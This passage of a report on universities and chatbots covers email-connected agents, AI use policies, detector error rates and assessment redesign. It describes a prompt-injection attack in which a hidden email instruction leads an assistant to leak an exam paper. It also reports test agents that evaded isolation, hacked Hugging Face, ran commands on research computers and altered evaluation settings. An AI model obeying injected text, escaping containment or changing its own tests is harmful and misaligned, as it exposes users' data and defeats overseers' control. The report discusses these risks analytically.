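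A university could go further and monitor chats for signs of danger. In the closest case, which concerns a school, the parents of a 13-year-old in North Carolina sued Google in November 2026, alleging that Gemini, which she reached through a school-issued laptop, had helped her plan her suicide. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) reports that the school's own monitoring software flagged a document and alerted staff, who were able to intervene, while the complaint says that Google's products issued no alert. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), the account by the family's lawyers, adds that she had never looked for Gemini, which appeared in Google's search.

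Monitoring seems to have worked there, but most university students are adults, and many would take their worries elsewhere if they knew staff might read their chats. A university that scanned chats would probably also become responsible for acting on what it found, including at night and during holidays. An opt-in alert like Trusted Contact avoids most of these problems, so its absence from campus accounts is hard to defend.

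### Chatbots that can open the mailbox

An ordinary chatbot can use only what the user gives it, but an agent can also work in other systems. Staff at UC's head office (UCOP) can connect ChatGPT Edu to Microsoft Outlook. It can then search and summarise their email, draft replies, look up when colleagues are free, create or change meetings and respond to invitations. UCOP says it drafts replies rather than sending them, so staff have a chance to catch mistakes first, but calendar changes can reach other people straight away.

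Connecting a chatbot to a mailbox makes data classification harder to apply. People can check text before they paste it, but a connected chatbot may read whatever its search turns up. UC's guide counts routine email as P2 only if it contains nothing from a higher level, and most academic inboxes contain grades, complaints and the occasional sick note. Somebody who asks the chatbot to summarise the week's messages could give it medical information that would otherwise have needed a formal request.

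Strangers can exploit a chatbot that has access to a lecturer's email, because a language model can't always distinguish text it should read from instructions it should follow. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone might send a lecturer an ordinary-looking message with a hidden instruction to find the latest exam paper and copy it into a meeting invitation addressed to the attacker. When the lecturer asks the chatbot to tidy up the inbox, it could follow that instruction too. Suppliers train models to resist this and may ask users to confirm an action, but the risk grows with the chatbot's access. With a lecturer's access to the course site, it could read every student's work and might be able to change marks.

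The official account's one advantage here is that administrators can leave connections off, as Boulder did at launch, and use OpenAI's settings for agents. With a personal account, the user decides what to connect, unless the university's email system blocks outside apps. A university that offers no chatbot still needs to check whether its email system does this.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

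In July 2026, some agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI said that five agents had also run commands on its own research computers and changed the evaluation's settings. California's lawsuit of 16 November alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

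The incident shows that OpenAI failed to contain its own agents in an environment it had designed, and universities rely on OpenAI to limit what agents do in their staff's accounts. It is not evidence that campus chats leaked. The agents were not part of ChatGPT Edu, and a test of hacking skills is very different from an assistant that books meetings.

Anthropic and Google have also disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests, so choosing another supplier wouldn't remove the problem. A university can still ask each bidder how it separates research agents from customers' data, how quickly it would report an incident, and whether the university could switch off every agent at once without losing the chatbot. The University of California completed a risk assessment of OpenAI for its June 2024 contract, when the product was mostly a chat window. A product that can read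 staff email and change staff calendars needs a new assessment.

Until a supplier has good answers, a university can buy the chatbot and leave the connections off. Students would lose almost nothing, since they don't need an agent with access to their inbox to revise for an exam. It would be less convenient for staff, and a few would probably try to connect a personal account instead.

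## Do written rules and AI detectors control how chatbots are used?

Universities need rules on chatbot use whether or not they buy a chatbot, and most have put theirs in writing. Some also check students' work with AI detectors, software that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. Written rules seem to work best when a teacher states them for a particular task. Detectors have become much more accurate since 2023, but a flag is still weak grounds for accusing a student.

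### Kinds of rule

For *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 694 policy and guidance documents from 101 highly ranked American universities. The simplest rule in the collection is that students may not "make use of ChatGPT or other AI composition software". Some teachers decide request by request: "Students must obtain permission from me before using AI composition software". Others allow AI-generated text if students disclose it: "you must clearly indicate what was AI-generated and what was your own work".

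The University of Stirling in Scotland has a five-level scale for AI use, from prohibition to creative integration. A lecturer can set a level for each task, and students need to learn only one vocabulary for all their courses. *What UK university AI policies actually do* (Illingworth, 2026), a study for HEPI, names it as one of the four best British approaches.

Blanket bans on AI seem to be becoming less common. *From caution to adoption* examined more than 3,300 syllabuses at one American university. The share with a blanket ban fell from 57% in autumn 2023 to 23% in autumn 2025, while the number of courses requiring AI grew more than fivefold. Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026) describes the same trend in Igor Chirikov's study of more than 30,000 courses at a large public university in Texas. Data from two universities can't establish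 a national trend.

### What the policies contain

In most places, teachers decide how chatbots may be used in their courses. Parker and colleagues (2025) compared policies at 343 universities in five countries and found that they gave teachers wide discretion, according to the summary in Poudyal (2026), *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*. The policies' reasons and level of detail varied by region. LaFrance (2026) found in *Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence* that America's flagship public universities also leave most teaching decisions to individual courses. All 101 universities in the collection by Mehreen and colleagues had at least one document telling students to check with their instructor.

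There is a good reason for rules to differ between courses. A student in a reading course who has AI summarise the set texts doesn't practise the skill the course is meant to teach, but a course that prepares students for office work might reasonably teach them to use AI this way. The drawback is that a student taking five courses may have to follow five different rules.

Central guidance doesn't reduce the confusion much. The typical university in the American collection had six documents from four different offices. IT departments mostly wrote about confidential data, while academic integrity offices mostly wrote about penalties, so a student would need to read both and work out how they fit together. AI agents did most of the labelling in this study. A researcher checked 342 of their labels and confirmed 331, but did not check for passages the agents had missed.

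Illingworth looked for AI policies that were publicly available on 16 February 2026 at 163 British degree-awarding institutions, and found no usable policy for 67 of them (41%). Some of those institutions probably keep a policy behind a login, where current students can read it but applicants can't.

Illingworth then counted words in the other 96 policies and classed 86% as educational, because words about teaching and support, such as "learning" and "skills", heavily outnumbered words about detection and punishment. But a close reading of 19 of them found that this label was misleading for 12. Eight worked mainly as systems for detecting misconduct, and four used the language of education only superficially. (HEPI's summary of Illingworth gives only the eight.) Southampton's policy, for example, begins with the hope that graduates will be "critically digitally literate" and soon moves on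 to "disciplinary action that may result in penalties on your marks". At Liverpool, a student who refuses to declare AI use "may be attempting to hide the fact that the work is not their own".

Where a policy was placed predicted its approach better than its wording did. Seven of the 19 policies were part of academic misconduct rules, and six of those focused on detection. The exception was Durham University's policy for courses it runs with the Church of England. Durham distinguishes misconduct from "unwise or unethical" use, for which it won't discipline students. It also tells teachers not to require students to use AI, the accommodation that objectors elsewhere have asked for.

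Illingworth was the only coder and chose the 19 policies for variety, so the proportions can't be assumed to hold for the whole sector. I also think the study is too hard on plain rules. It criticises Southampton for listing acceptable and unacceptable uses, but a student with an essay due soon probably wants that list. It calls Loughborough's instructions to save AI outputs and describe their use an audit trail, which is accurate, but an innocent student facing an accusation would be glad to have one.

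### Fifteen cases at twenty universities

To test the rules from the student's side, Poudyal wrote 15 short cases and used public documents to work out how each of 20 Australian universities would classify them. The rules clearly prohibited what the student had done in 40% of the 300 results, might have prohibited it in 32%, and allowed it on conditions in 9%. Poudyal found no answer in the documents for the other 19%. None counted as clearly permitted, because Poudyal reserved that label for unconditional permission. The table shows how many universities fell into each category for six of the cases.

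| What the student did | Allowed on conditions | Possible breach | Clearly prohibited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write an outline and said so | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Kept one AI-written paragraph and said so | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Had AI write most of the first draft and said so | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Found sources with AI, then checked them | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Cited references that AI had invented | 0 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
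| Had AI write an outline when the task banned AI | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The rules on chatbots are vaguest about using them to plan an essay or find sources, which leaves no AI-written text in the essay. They are clearest when the assignment bans them. A line from the lecturer on the assignment sheet can therefore make the rules clearer to students than a long university policy.

Disclosing AI use made little difference. When Poudyal changed the paragraph case so that the student did not disclose it, 14 of the 20 universities gave the same answer as before and only four became stricter. Disclosure doesn't help a student at a university that requires permission before using AI.

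It matters more whether a university has a default for when the teacher says nothing. Neither Curtin University nor RMIT University mentioned generative AI in the binding rules that Poudyal examined for these cases. Curtin's guidance requires written permission unless the student has been told otherwise, and only one of its 15 cases had no answer. RMIT refers students to their course instructions without a default, and ten of its 15 cases had no answer. RMIT could fix most of these gaps by adding a one-sentence default. The drawback of Curtin's default is that students must ask when their teacher has said nothing.

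A second person, working independently from the same codebook, agreed with Poudyal on only 43 of 75 cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The disagreement also supports the main point, since a first-year student is unlikely to be better than these two readers at working out what the documents allow.

### Whether students know the rules

Neumann, Bischof and colleagues surveyed 151 students in one department of the University of Applied Sciences and Arts in Hannover at the end of 2024 (*A Systematic AI Adoption Framework for Higher Education*, 2026). In nearly every year group, most students said they didn't know the rules on AI. About 44% were unsure whether their own use complied, 37% thought it did and 19% thought they might be breaking the rules. The department had set up a working group soon after ChatGPT appeared, and the university had added AI to its rules on theses and written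 assignments. Many students were still uncertain at the end of their degrees, although Neumann and colleagues had expected them to learn the rules as they progressed.

That survey is two years old and covered a small group of volunteers in one place, but a much larger one gives a similar picture. The Digital Education Council's 2026 survey had more than 45,000 responses from students and staff in 35 countries, and 57% of the students said they lacked adequate guidance on using AI in assessments, according to The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI*. Having a policy is not enough. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) notes that most British institutions now have one, yet students still worry about being accused of cheating.

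People can break a rule against AI use even after signing it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied almost 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. In the 2025 round, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector identified as mainly AI-written. The share who broke the rule is probably higher, because this figure leaves out people who used AI for only part of an essay.

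Applicants have more reason to cheat than most students, because they are competing for places and nobody at the university knows how they write. The programme also never screened the essays, so applicants risked little by breaking the rule. But students also risk little by breaking the rules on many essays they write at home. One student told Mehreen and colleagues about a course that banned AI, but as far as the student could tell, breaking the ban had no consequences. Another had seen classmates use AI without being punished and earn better grades.

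Rules may not affect learning much either. *Does AI Policy Matter for Learning?*, Martingano's survey of instructors across the Universities of Wisconsin, found no apparent link between a course's AI policy and how well its students mastered the material. Severe penalties and suspicions of rule-breaking were both common.

### Why students hide their use

In interviews by Mehreen and colleagues, teachers and students discussed disclosure more than any other rule. Many students found a short statement the easiest way to acknowledge AI, but some still hid their use. One said, "I pretend that I generate everything by myself". Another didn't ask a teacher for permission for fear of hearing "no" when everyone else was using AI anyway. A student whose teacher had encouraged AI and wanted only a correct citation treated disclosure as routine.

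Mehreen and colleagues argue that telling students it is dishonest to pass off AI-generated work as their own can make them hide it, while telling them they are responsible for any errors in the work can make them more open. This is plausible, but the evidence is what 20 students and 20 teachers said about rules, and nobody measured what the students then did. A university could test it by giving parallel classes the same assignment with differently worded rules and comparing how many students disclosed using AI.

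The students' fears have some basis. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate essays for quality and guess which ones AI had written. The officers rated essays lower when they thought AI had written them, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality. The rules there banned AI, so some penalty is understandable. But lecturers who allow AI may feel the same distaste without noticing it. They could reassure students by saying in advance that disclosure won't affect the mark.

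Teachers complain instead that a one-line disclosure tells them too little. As one put it, "it's just not enough to say I use the tool". They want to know what the student used it for, but a longer report takes more time to write and to read. One teacher thought handling permission requests was impractical in a class of 200. Another had watched colleagues with total bans spend a lot of time looking for AI use, meeting students and reporting cases. The 13 American computer science instructors interviewed for *To Police or to Guide* (Gu, Santo and colleagues, 2026) also described a growing burden of policing and worse relationships with their students.

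### How a detector scores an essay

A university may be tempted to leave this work to software. Developers train modern detectors on many texts by people and by LLMs until the programs can pick up small differences in style. When a teacher uploads an essay, the detector estimates how likely it is that AI wrote it. GPTZero, a popular commercial detector, estimates the probability that a text is human-written, AI-written or mixed, then reports the most likely category with a confidence level. The user or the company decides how high a score must be for a text to be flagged. A higher threshold falsely flags fewer students but misses more AI text.

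An AI detector gives the teacher a score that neither the teacher nor the student can check, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the source the student copied.

The best detectors now rarely flag purely human writing as AI-written. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and a rival, Pangram, flagged none of the 200 human texts and caught all the AI-written ones. Isley and colleagues ran both detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. Each applicant had submitted about five essays, so the error rate per essay was lower.

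Detectors do much worse on writing that is partly human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested them on abstracts of research papers that AI had lightly edited. The table gives the share that each detector flagged at its middle threshold.

| Abstracts | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Published 2013–15, unedited | 0% | 0% |
| Published 2013–15, after light AI editing | 38% | 64% |
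| Published 2023–25, after light AI editing | 49% | 80% |

These flags aren't exactly errors, because AI did change the text, and GPTZero deliberately labels human writing as AI-written if AI has rewritten it. But they don't show whether the student did the thinking, which is what the teacher needs to know. Only five of Poudyal's 20 universities clearly prohibited having AI rewrite a student's language even when the student disclosed it, so a flag often wouldn't even show that the student had broken a rule.

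### What a small error rate means for 10,000 essays

Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays in a term, and AI has written 1,000 of them. If its detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag 800 AI-written essays and 90 human ones, so about one accused student in ten is innocent. It will also miss 200 AI-written essays.

That proportion depends on how many students cheat. If AI wrote only 200 of the 10,000 essays, the same detector would flag 160 of them and 98 human ones, so 38% of the accused would be innocent. A flagged student is not 99% likely to be guilty in either example, although a teacher who sees "1% false positives" in an advertisement could easily think so. With Pangram's false-positive rate of 0.3%, the detector in the original example would flag 27 innocent students instead of 90.

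The risk of a false flag also adds up over a degree. A student who submits 30 honest essays, each with a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, has about a 26% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because people tend to keep the same writing style, so most students would never be flagged while a few would be flagged repeatedly.

### Second-language writers

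The best-known evidence that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language is from 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many early detectors measured how predictable a text was, and second-language writers often choose common words and simple sentences, as LLMs do.

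Newer detectors seem to have largely fixed this. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero falsely flagged older essays more often when the applicants were international or had taken TOEFL or a similar test. They were applying to a competitive American master's programme, so their English was probably better than that of many students, and the result may not hold for first-year students on degrees taught in English.

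Even a detector that treats everyone equally can harm second-language writers more. In the 2025 round, 69% of international applicants had at least one essay flagged as AI-written, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. If international students are more likely to polish their writing with AI, a detector that flags light editing will flag more of them, even at universities that allow polishing. For students on visas, a misconduct case can also put their right to stay in the country at risk.

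### The Australian Catholic University cases

The Australian Catholic University (ACU) shows what can happen when a university acts on many AI detector flags. In October 2025 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that ACU had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university dismissed about a quarter of the referrals after investigating. Some students had to hand over notes and internet histories to prove they had done their own work, and one waited months for her results. ACU said the figures were substantially overstated. It had stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

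If the ABC's total is right, about 1,500 referrals were dismissed. A dismissal doesn't prove that the student was innocent, and some students whose cases were upheld may have been innocent but had no drafts to show. Still, the share dismissed is well above the one in ten in the worked example. Turnitin had promised better results when it launched the detector in 2023, claiming a false-positive rate below 1% for documents it scored as at least 20% AI-written (Volt's *Higher ed grapples with AI's impact*).

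Other universities had already given up on detectors. Vanderbilt turned off Turnitin's in August 2023, after calculating that a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers in a year. One teacher told Mehreen and colleagues that their university didn't want staff to use detectors, which left them relying on trust. Another wasn't confident enough to act on a flag, saying they would have to be "very confident" to do so.

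Illingworth argues that universities should abandon detection because the technology is unreliable, encourages an arms race and harms the students whom a false accusation would hurt most. Detectors are now more reliable than they were on text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, but edited text is still a problem, and so is the harm to students. A sensible compromise would be to let a flag prompt a conversation about the essay but never serve as the only evidence. Detectors are better suited to estimating how common AI use is across a whole group, as Isley and colleagues did, because a few mistakes barely change the total and no student is accused as a result.

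### Can markers tell?

Human markers are not a dependable substitute for AI detectors. In a 2024 study at the University of Reading, Scarfe and colleagues submitted GPT-4's answers to online psychology exams under the names of invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the test, failed to flag 94% of the AI's answers. On average, these answers scored half a grade boundary higher than those of real students.

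The admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues did better, partly because the researchers had told them to look for AI. Given one AI-written essay and one human essay, they would have picked out the AI-written one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. But GPTZero flagged as AI-written about 30% of the essays they judged more likely to be human. One of the five officers gave almost every essay the same score.

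The markers at Reading were working when few people had seen much AI writing. Experience has probably made lecturers more suspicious since, but the models have also improved. In 2026, a lecturer marking a good essay written at home often can't tell whether the student wrote it, so some universities now supervise certain tasks and allow AI in all the others.

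## Can assessment be redesigned so that use need not be policed?

A lecturer who tells students to use AI only for editing a take-home essay can't check whether they obey, so the mark may reflect the student's understanding, the chatbot's abilities or a mixture that nobody can separate. Corbin, Dawson and Liu argue in *Talk is cheap* (2025) that such instructions can't protect the value of a degree, so universities must change the tasks themselves.

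Their argument rests on assessment validity, which means that a task measures what it is supposed to measure. In an article on Stuff, a South African technology site, they ask whether a take-home task now measures what students can do, how well they use AI or how much they paid for it. They call a new rule a discursive change because it works only if students understand and choose to follow it, whereas a structural change alters the task itself. For example, a lecturer could keep the essay and add ten minutes of questions about it in person. Newton and Draper (2025) apply the same reasoning to whole degrees, which lose their value as evidence if students cheated to get the grades behind them.

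Most universities still rely on rules. Ansari examined 55 policy documents, nearly half of them British, and found that 31 define named categories of permitted use. Only 21 mention checking through an oral exam or a record of how the student worked. Ansari was the only human coder and had help from an AI model, so these counts are rough.

The argument is strong for marks that count towards a degree, but weaker as a reason to drop instructions altogether. Universities have never been able to check whether a parent helped with an essay, yet they still tell students not to get that help. Honest students also benefit from knowing what a task is for.

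### The Australian regulator's three options

The Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), which regulates Australian universities, adopted much of this argument early. Its *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (2023) called for several kinds of evidence of what students have learned, and for teaching students to use AI well. By July 2024 every Australian higher education provider had sent the agency an action plan.

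The agency then commissioned a guide from eight specialists. In *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) call detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible". They conclude that allowing AI for part of an unsupervised task usually means allowing it for the whole task. Detectors have improved since then, but they still can't show who did the thinking. Dawson and Liu were among the eight, so the guide isn't independent support for their paper.

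Lodge and colleagues describe three ways to organise supervised checks:

| Where students are checked | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In every course, with a supervised task that they must pass | Quick to introduce, and lecturers keep control | Dozens of tasks to secure and staff |
| At points spread across the whole degree | Fewer supervised tasks | Teaching teams must coordinate closely |
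| Across the degree for some parts, in each course for others | Universities can introduce it in stages | Students may find the variation confusing |

They favour checks across the whole degree, but concede that few universities have made this work where students choose many of their own courses. This approach suits medicine and other professional degrees better. They also warn that universities may go back to timed exams because these are familiar.

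In May 2025 TEQSA announced that it would move from advice to regulation in 2026, according to the University of Sydney's *Navigating AI in Higher Education*. Several universities have set their own deadlines. Curtin University disabled Turnitin's AI detector in January 2026, and from January 2027 each of its degrees must use either checks in every course or checks across the degree. From January 2027, UNSW (2026) requires supervised checks of each degree's promised learning outcomes, and a year later it requires a degree-wide approach.

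### How Sydney's two lanes work

Liu and his Sydney colleague Adam Bridgeman set out the two-lane approach in 2023, in the University of Sydney's *What to do about assessments if we can’t out-design or out-run AI?*. They saw no workable middle ground between supervising a task and accepting that students may use AI for it. It works like this:

1. The university puts every assessed task in one of two lanes. Secure tasks take place in person under supervision. Everything else is open, including online quizzes and presentations by video call.
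2. In a secure task, the examiner decides whether students may use AI. In an open task, nobody may ban or restrict it.
3. The teachers of each degree list what its graduates should be able to do, and choose points at which to check those abilities under supervision.
4. They redesign the open tasks so that students practise the same abilities, with advice on which uses of AI help.

Supervised assessments can allow AI. Sydney gives the example of an architecture student who uses image-generating AI in a mock client meeting with an examiner present.

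The change has taken the University of Sydney years. In the second half of 2024, its lecturers still had to tell students whether they could use AI. The new categories came into use in the second semester of 2025. Faculties had until the end of that year to write an assessment plan for every degree, with 2026 set aside for redesigning the tasks. *The Sydney Assessment Framework* also requires a written final exam to count for 30–60% of a course's mark, and an oral exam for 10–60%.

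The University of Sydney rejects scales of permitted use like Stirling's. "Any unenforceable restriction damages assessment validity", according to its *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*. The university can't catch all plagiarism either, but Sydney argues that the cases differ because graduates need to use AI well and don't need to plagiarise. This is fair, but it means the policy depends on AI being useful as well as on bans being unenforceable. A lecturer who thinks AI ruins a particular exercise can only advise against using it or move the exercise into a supervised class.

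That lecturer has some reason to worry, because students in the learning trials who let a chatbot do their practice tended to learn less. Sydney answers that such students will fail the secure tasks. The prospect of failing is a good deterrent if the secure task is a month away, but a weak one if it is a year away and the student has an essay due tomorrow.

The two-lane approach also gives universities more reason to provide a chatbot. If every unsupervised task allows AI, students with better tools have an advantage on all these tasks, which is why Sydney points students to the tools it supplies.

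### A three-year degree, worked through

Suppose a history degree promises that its graduates know their period, can interpret an unfamiliar source, can write an argument from evidence and can carry out a research project. It could check all four under supervision with four tasks:

| When | Supervised task | Abilities checked | Open tasks that allow AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 20-minute oral on a letter the student hasn't seen before | Interpreting a source | Essays, reading notes, quizzes |
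| End of year 2 | Three-hour essay, written in an exam room from a pack of documents | Interpreting a source, writing an argument | Longer essays, a group exhibition |
| Middle of year 3 | Written exam without notes | Knowledge of the period, writing an argument | Seminar papers |
| End of year 3 | 30-minute oral on the dissertation | Carrying out research, knowledge of the period | The dissertation |

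This invented example follows one of Sydney's suggested models, in which students must pass a secure task each year, with practice beforehand and more than one attempt.

A student who has a chatbot write every first-year essay will probably struggle in the first oral. The examiners only have to decide whether the student can interpret the letter, so they don't have to prove that the student used AI. The student can study and try again, and the university finds the problem after one year instead of never. An innocent student doesn't have to hand over a browsing history to defend an essay.

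If a degree has 24 courses and 120 students in a year group, one supervised task per course means 2,880 sittings by the time the group graduates, compared with 480 under the plan above. But each sitting matters more under the plan, and a student who changes subject halfway through may miss one of the checks.

Grades are a harder problem. Liu and Bridgeman originally wanted open tasks to carry more weight than secure ones, because students do most of their learning there. Suppose open tasks count for 60% of a course. A student who gets 85 on them with a chatbot's help and 50 in the supervised exam ends up with 71, while a classmate who gets 65 on both ends up with 65. Both pass the exam, but the weaker student gets the higher grade.

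Sydney has discussed grading only the secure tasks and marking open ones as pass or fail. The grade would then be reliable, but Sydney also says that marks make students put effort into open tasks. The approach doesn't yet have a convincing way to get both reliable grades and that effort. Employers and postgraduate courses look at grades, so showing only that every student deserved to pass isn't enough.

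### How exposed British degrees are

*Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a report for the think tank Policy Exchange by Newton, a neuroscientist at Swansea University. The report found that 78% of British universities used remote online exams for marks that count. Only 10% monitored all of them online, and 70% planned to continue without supervision. About a third of the universities' policies on these exams didn't mention generative AI.

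The report came out in August 2026, but the information requests behind it went to 120 universities in 2024, and some of them have probably changed their exams since. Even so, the figures show how slowly universities reacted, because ChatGPT had been available for more than a year by then.

Policy Exchange wants an immediate end to unsupervised remote exams and a return to in-person assessment. It cites the Solicitors Qualifying Exam, a national test for English lawyers, as a sign that employers and professions no longer trust universities' marks. The exam began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so it reflects an older worry about inconsistent standards between universities.

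The Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), which reviews standards at British universities, published *The Perfect Storm* in July 2026. The report drew on student focus groups, staff discussions and the QAA's own reviews of universities. AI came up in about one in ten of those reviews in 2023 and more than half in 2025. The most common concern in the reviews was that students on the same degree faced different rules from one lecturer to the next. The QAA also found that two-lane models appeared more often in policy documents than in everyday teaching.

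In HEPI's surveys, the share of UK students who said their assessment had changed because of AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 65% in 2026. These figures don't show whether the new tasks measure what students know any better.

In November 2026, the Office for Students published research with Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching. The researchers spoke to nearly 100 students and more than 200 staff. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), which summarises the findings for the two organisations, reports that many courses had made their most important assessments robust. However, students could still complete others with AI without showing the knowledge or skills that the tasks were meant to test. The research doesn't estimate how many assessments this affects, and its participants may not be typical.

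The regulator's advice is close to the two-lane approach. Effective assessment will often need to exclude AI by using exams, presentations, performances or practical tasks, and universities should carefully review any task that allows it. Fleming and Harrison-Graves praise the University of Bath, where each task either takes place in a closed, AI-free setting or assumes that students will use AI.

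Press coverage concentrated on exams. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reported that the regulator was urging universities to consider in-person and closed-book tests. Its *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) quoted Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, calling a return to in-person assessment the "worst thing" universities could do. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework. Rust's argument fits the regulator's advice better than the headlines do, since the regulator's list also includes presentations and practical tasks.

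Fleming and Harrison-Graves say that heavy-handed intervention could hold back innovation, so the English regulator seems less inclined than the Australian one to prescribe a method. It could still impose sanctions on universities that don't meet its requirements, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026).

### Staff time and rooms

Supervision takes a lot of staff time. Staff told the QAA that oral exams for a whole year group generally take longer than reading the students' work, and that marking a portfolio of drafts takes longer than marking a final essay. In the history degree above, the two orals take 50 minutes per student. For 120 students that is 100 hours of examiner time, or 200 with two examiners, not counting feedback or resits.

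A department could recover some of that time by dropping other exams or marking open tasks more lightly. Lodge and colleagues expect degree-wide assessment to bring savings in the long run but substantial costs during the transition. Universities that are cutting jobs may struggle to pay those costs.

Rooms are the other limit, and some staff told the QAA they had trouble finding any large enough. In 2024, Sydney's students submitted assessed work 2.2 million times and sat about 287,000 final exams and supervised tests. Supervising everything would take nearly eight times as many sittings, though this comparison leaves out tasks supervised in ordinary classes. This is a strong argument for supervising only a few well-chosen tasks.

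### Disabled and distance students

Oral exams can disadvantage students who stammer, are deaf or become very anxious when speaking, and timed written exams can disadvantage students with dyslexia. Lodge and colleagues warn that falling back on timed exams could worsen existing inequalities. Staff at the QAA's discussions had similar concerns about oral exams.

Universities can reduce the harm by offering more than one format, extra time and further attempts. A secure task can also allow particular tools, so a student who relies on AI transcription can still use it in the exam room. But each adjustment takes staff time, and a university under financial pressure may offer fewer than students need.

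Students who study from home may find it hard to get to an in-person exam. Sydney doesn't consider remote supervision secure enough, and expects that by 2027 all its online degrees will probably need some in-person assessment, perhaps at exam centres, partner institutions or short residential courses. Many people choose an online degree because they have a job or children, or live far from a campus. Universities should tell them about the travel before they enrol. A few in-person assessments across the degree would also be much easier for them than one in every course.

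### Long essays and exam stress

Supervised tasks are short, but some of the most valuable work in a degree takes months. Sydney classes dissertations as open, so students can still write them, but the finished text no longer proves what they could do alone. An oral can show that a student understands the argument and the choices behind it, but not that the student could have written the dissertation, which is why the history example also has supervised writing. Nobody can supervise months of independent research, so some doubt will remain about whether a student could have done the work alone.

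Fewer checks also make each one more stressful. Students who must pass a single oral to enter their second year may worry about it for months. The alternative is to watch students work throughout the term, but staff told the QAA that this can make students feel that assessment never stops, and some students felt that the checks were there to catch cheating. Allowing students several attempts at a few tasks seems the better compromise, although resits use up some of the time saved by having fewer checks.

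### Cheating under supervision

Supervised exams are becoming harder to secure. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an expert who called a New Zealand case "the tip of the iceberg" and thought a ban on smart glasses wouldn't solve the problem. Sydney's rules already require supervisors to be able to control glasses, rings and earpieces.

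Dawson told a QAA podcast that no assessment is AI-proof, and that several imperfect ones reveal more than one good one. If a cheat had a 30% chance of getting through each of four supervised tasks, the chance of getting through all four would be less than 1%, assuming the tasks had different weaknesses. Four written exams in the same hall would give much less protection, because smart glasses that went undetected in the first would probably go undetected in the rest. A conversation with an examiner who can ask follow-up questions is harder to fake, which is a good reason to fund at least one.

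A former Australian chief scientist has a different answer, a "trust mark" for degrees that students earned personally (Times Higher Education's *New ‘trust mark’ promises to certify ‘personally earned’ degrees* (2026)). The mark might reassure employers, but it could be no more reliable than the assessments behind it.

### Whether anyone has measured the results

There seems to be no published study of whether a two-lane system makes degrees more trustworthy or helps students learn more. Sydney intends its assessment plans to show by the end of 2026 how every route through every degree meets national standards, but the plans will only describe where the checks are, without measuring how well they work. Fleming and Harrison-Graves say Bath's model has made its assessments more resilient, but they give no figures. Lodge and colleagues ask universities what data they are collecting on their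 reforms, which suggests that universities were often collecting none in 2025.

Carrigan is sympathetic to structural change but worries that, with so little money, it will take so long that trust in degrees could collapse first. So he wants universities to keep working on rules and guidance in the meantime. This seems right, since even Sydney hasn't finished after more than three years.

Universities already have most of the data they need to test the reforms. They could compare each student's marks on open and secure tasks that test the same ability. A widening gap would suggest that the open marks had become a poor measure of that ability. They could also record staff hours and check whether disabled students pass secure tasks as often as their classmates. Curtin will soon have some degrees that check students in every course and perhaps others that check them across the whole degree.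 It could compare the two groups, allowing for differences between the subjects in each.

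## Chatbots in research: access, rules and responsibility

Universities mark a student's essay to find out what the student can do, while journals publish a paper for what it adds to knowledge. A chatbot's help therefore doesn't defeat the purpose of a paper, as long as the paper is right and its authors are honest about how they produced it. Researchers can often check a chatbot's output, for example by running its code or testing its chemical predictions in a laboratory. Checking is much harder in history or anthropology, where the result is an interpretation. A doctoral thesis serves both purposes, because it is a piece of research and also an exam.

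Competitive pressure is also stronger in research than in teaching. Laboratories compete for grants and to publish first, so one with a much stronger model could gain a large advantage over the others.

### What a stronger model adds

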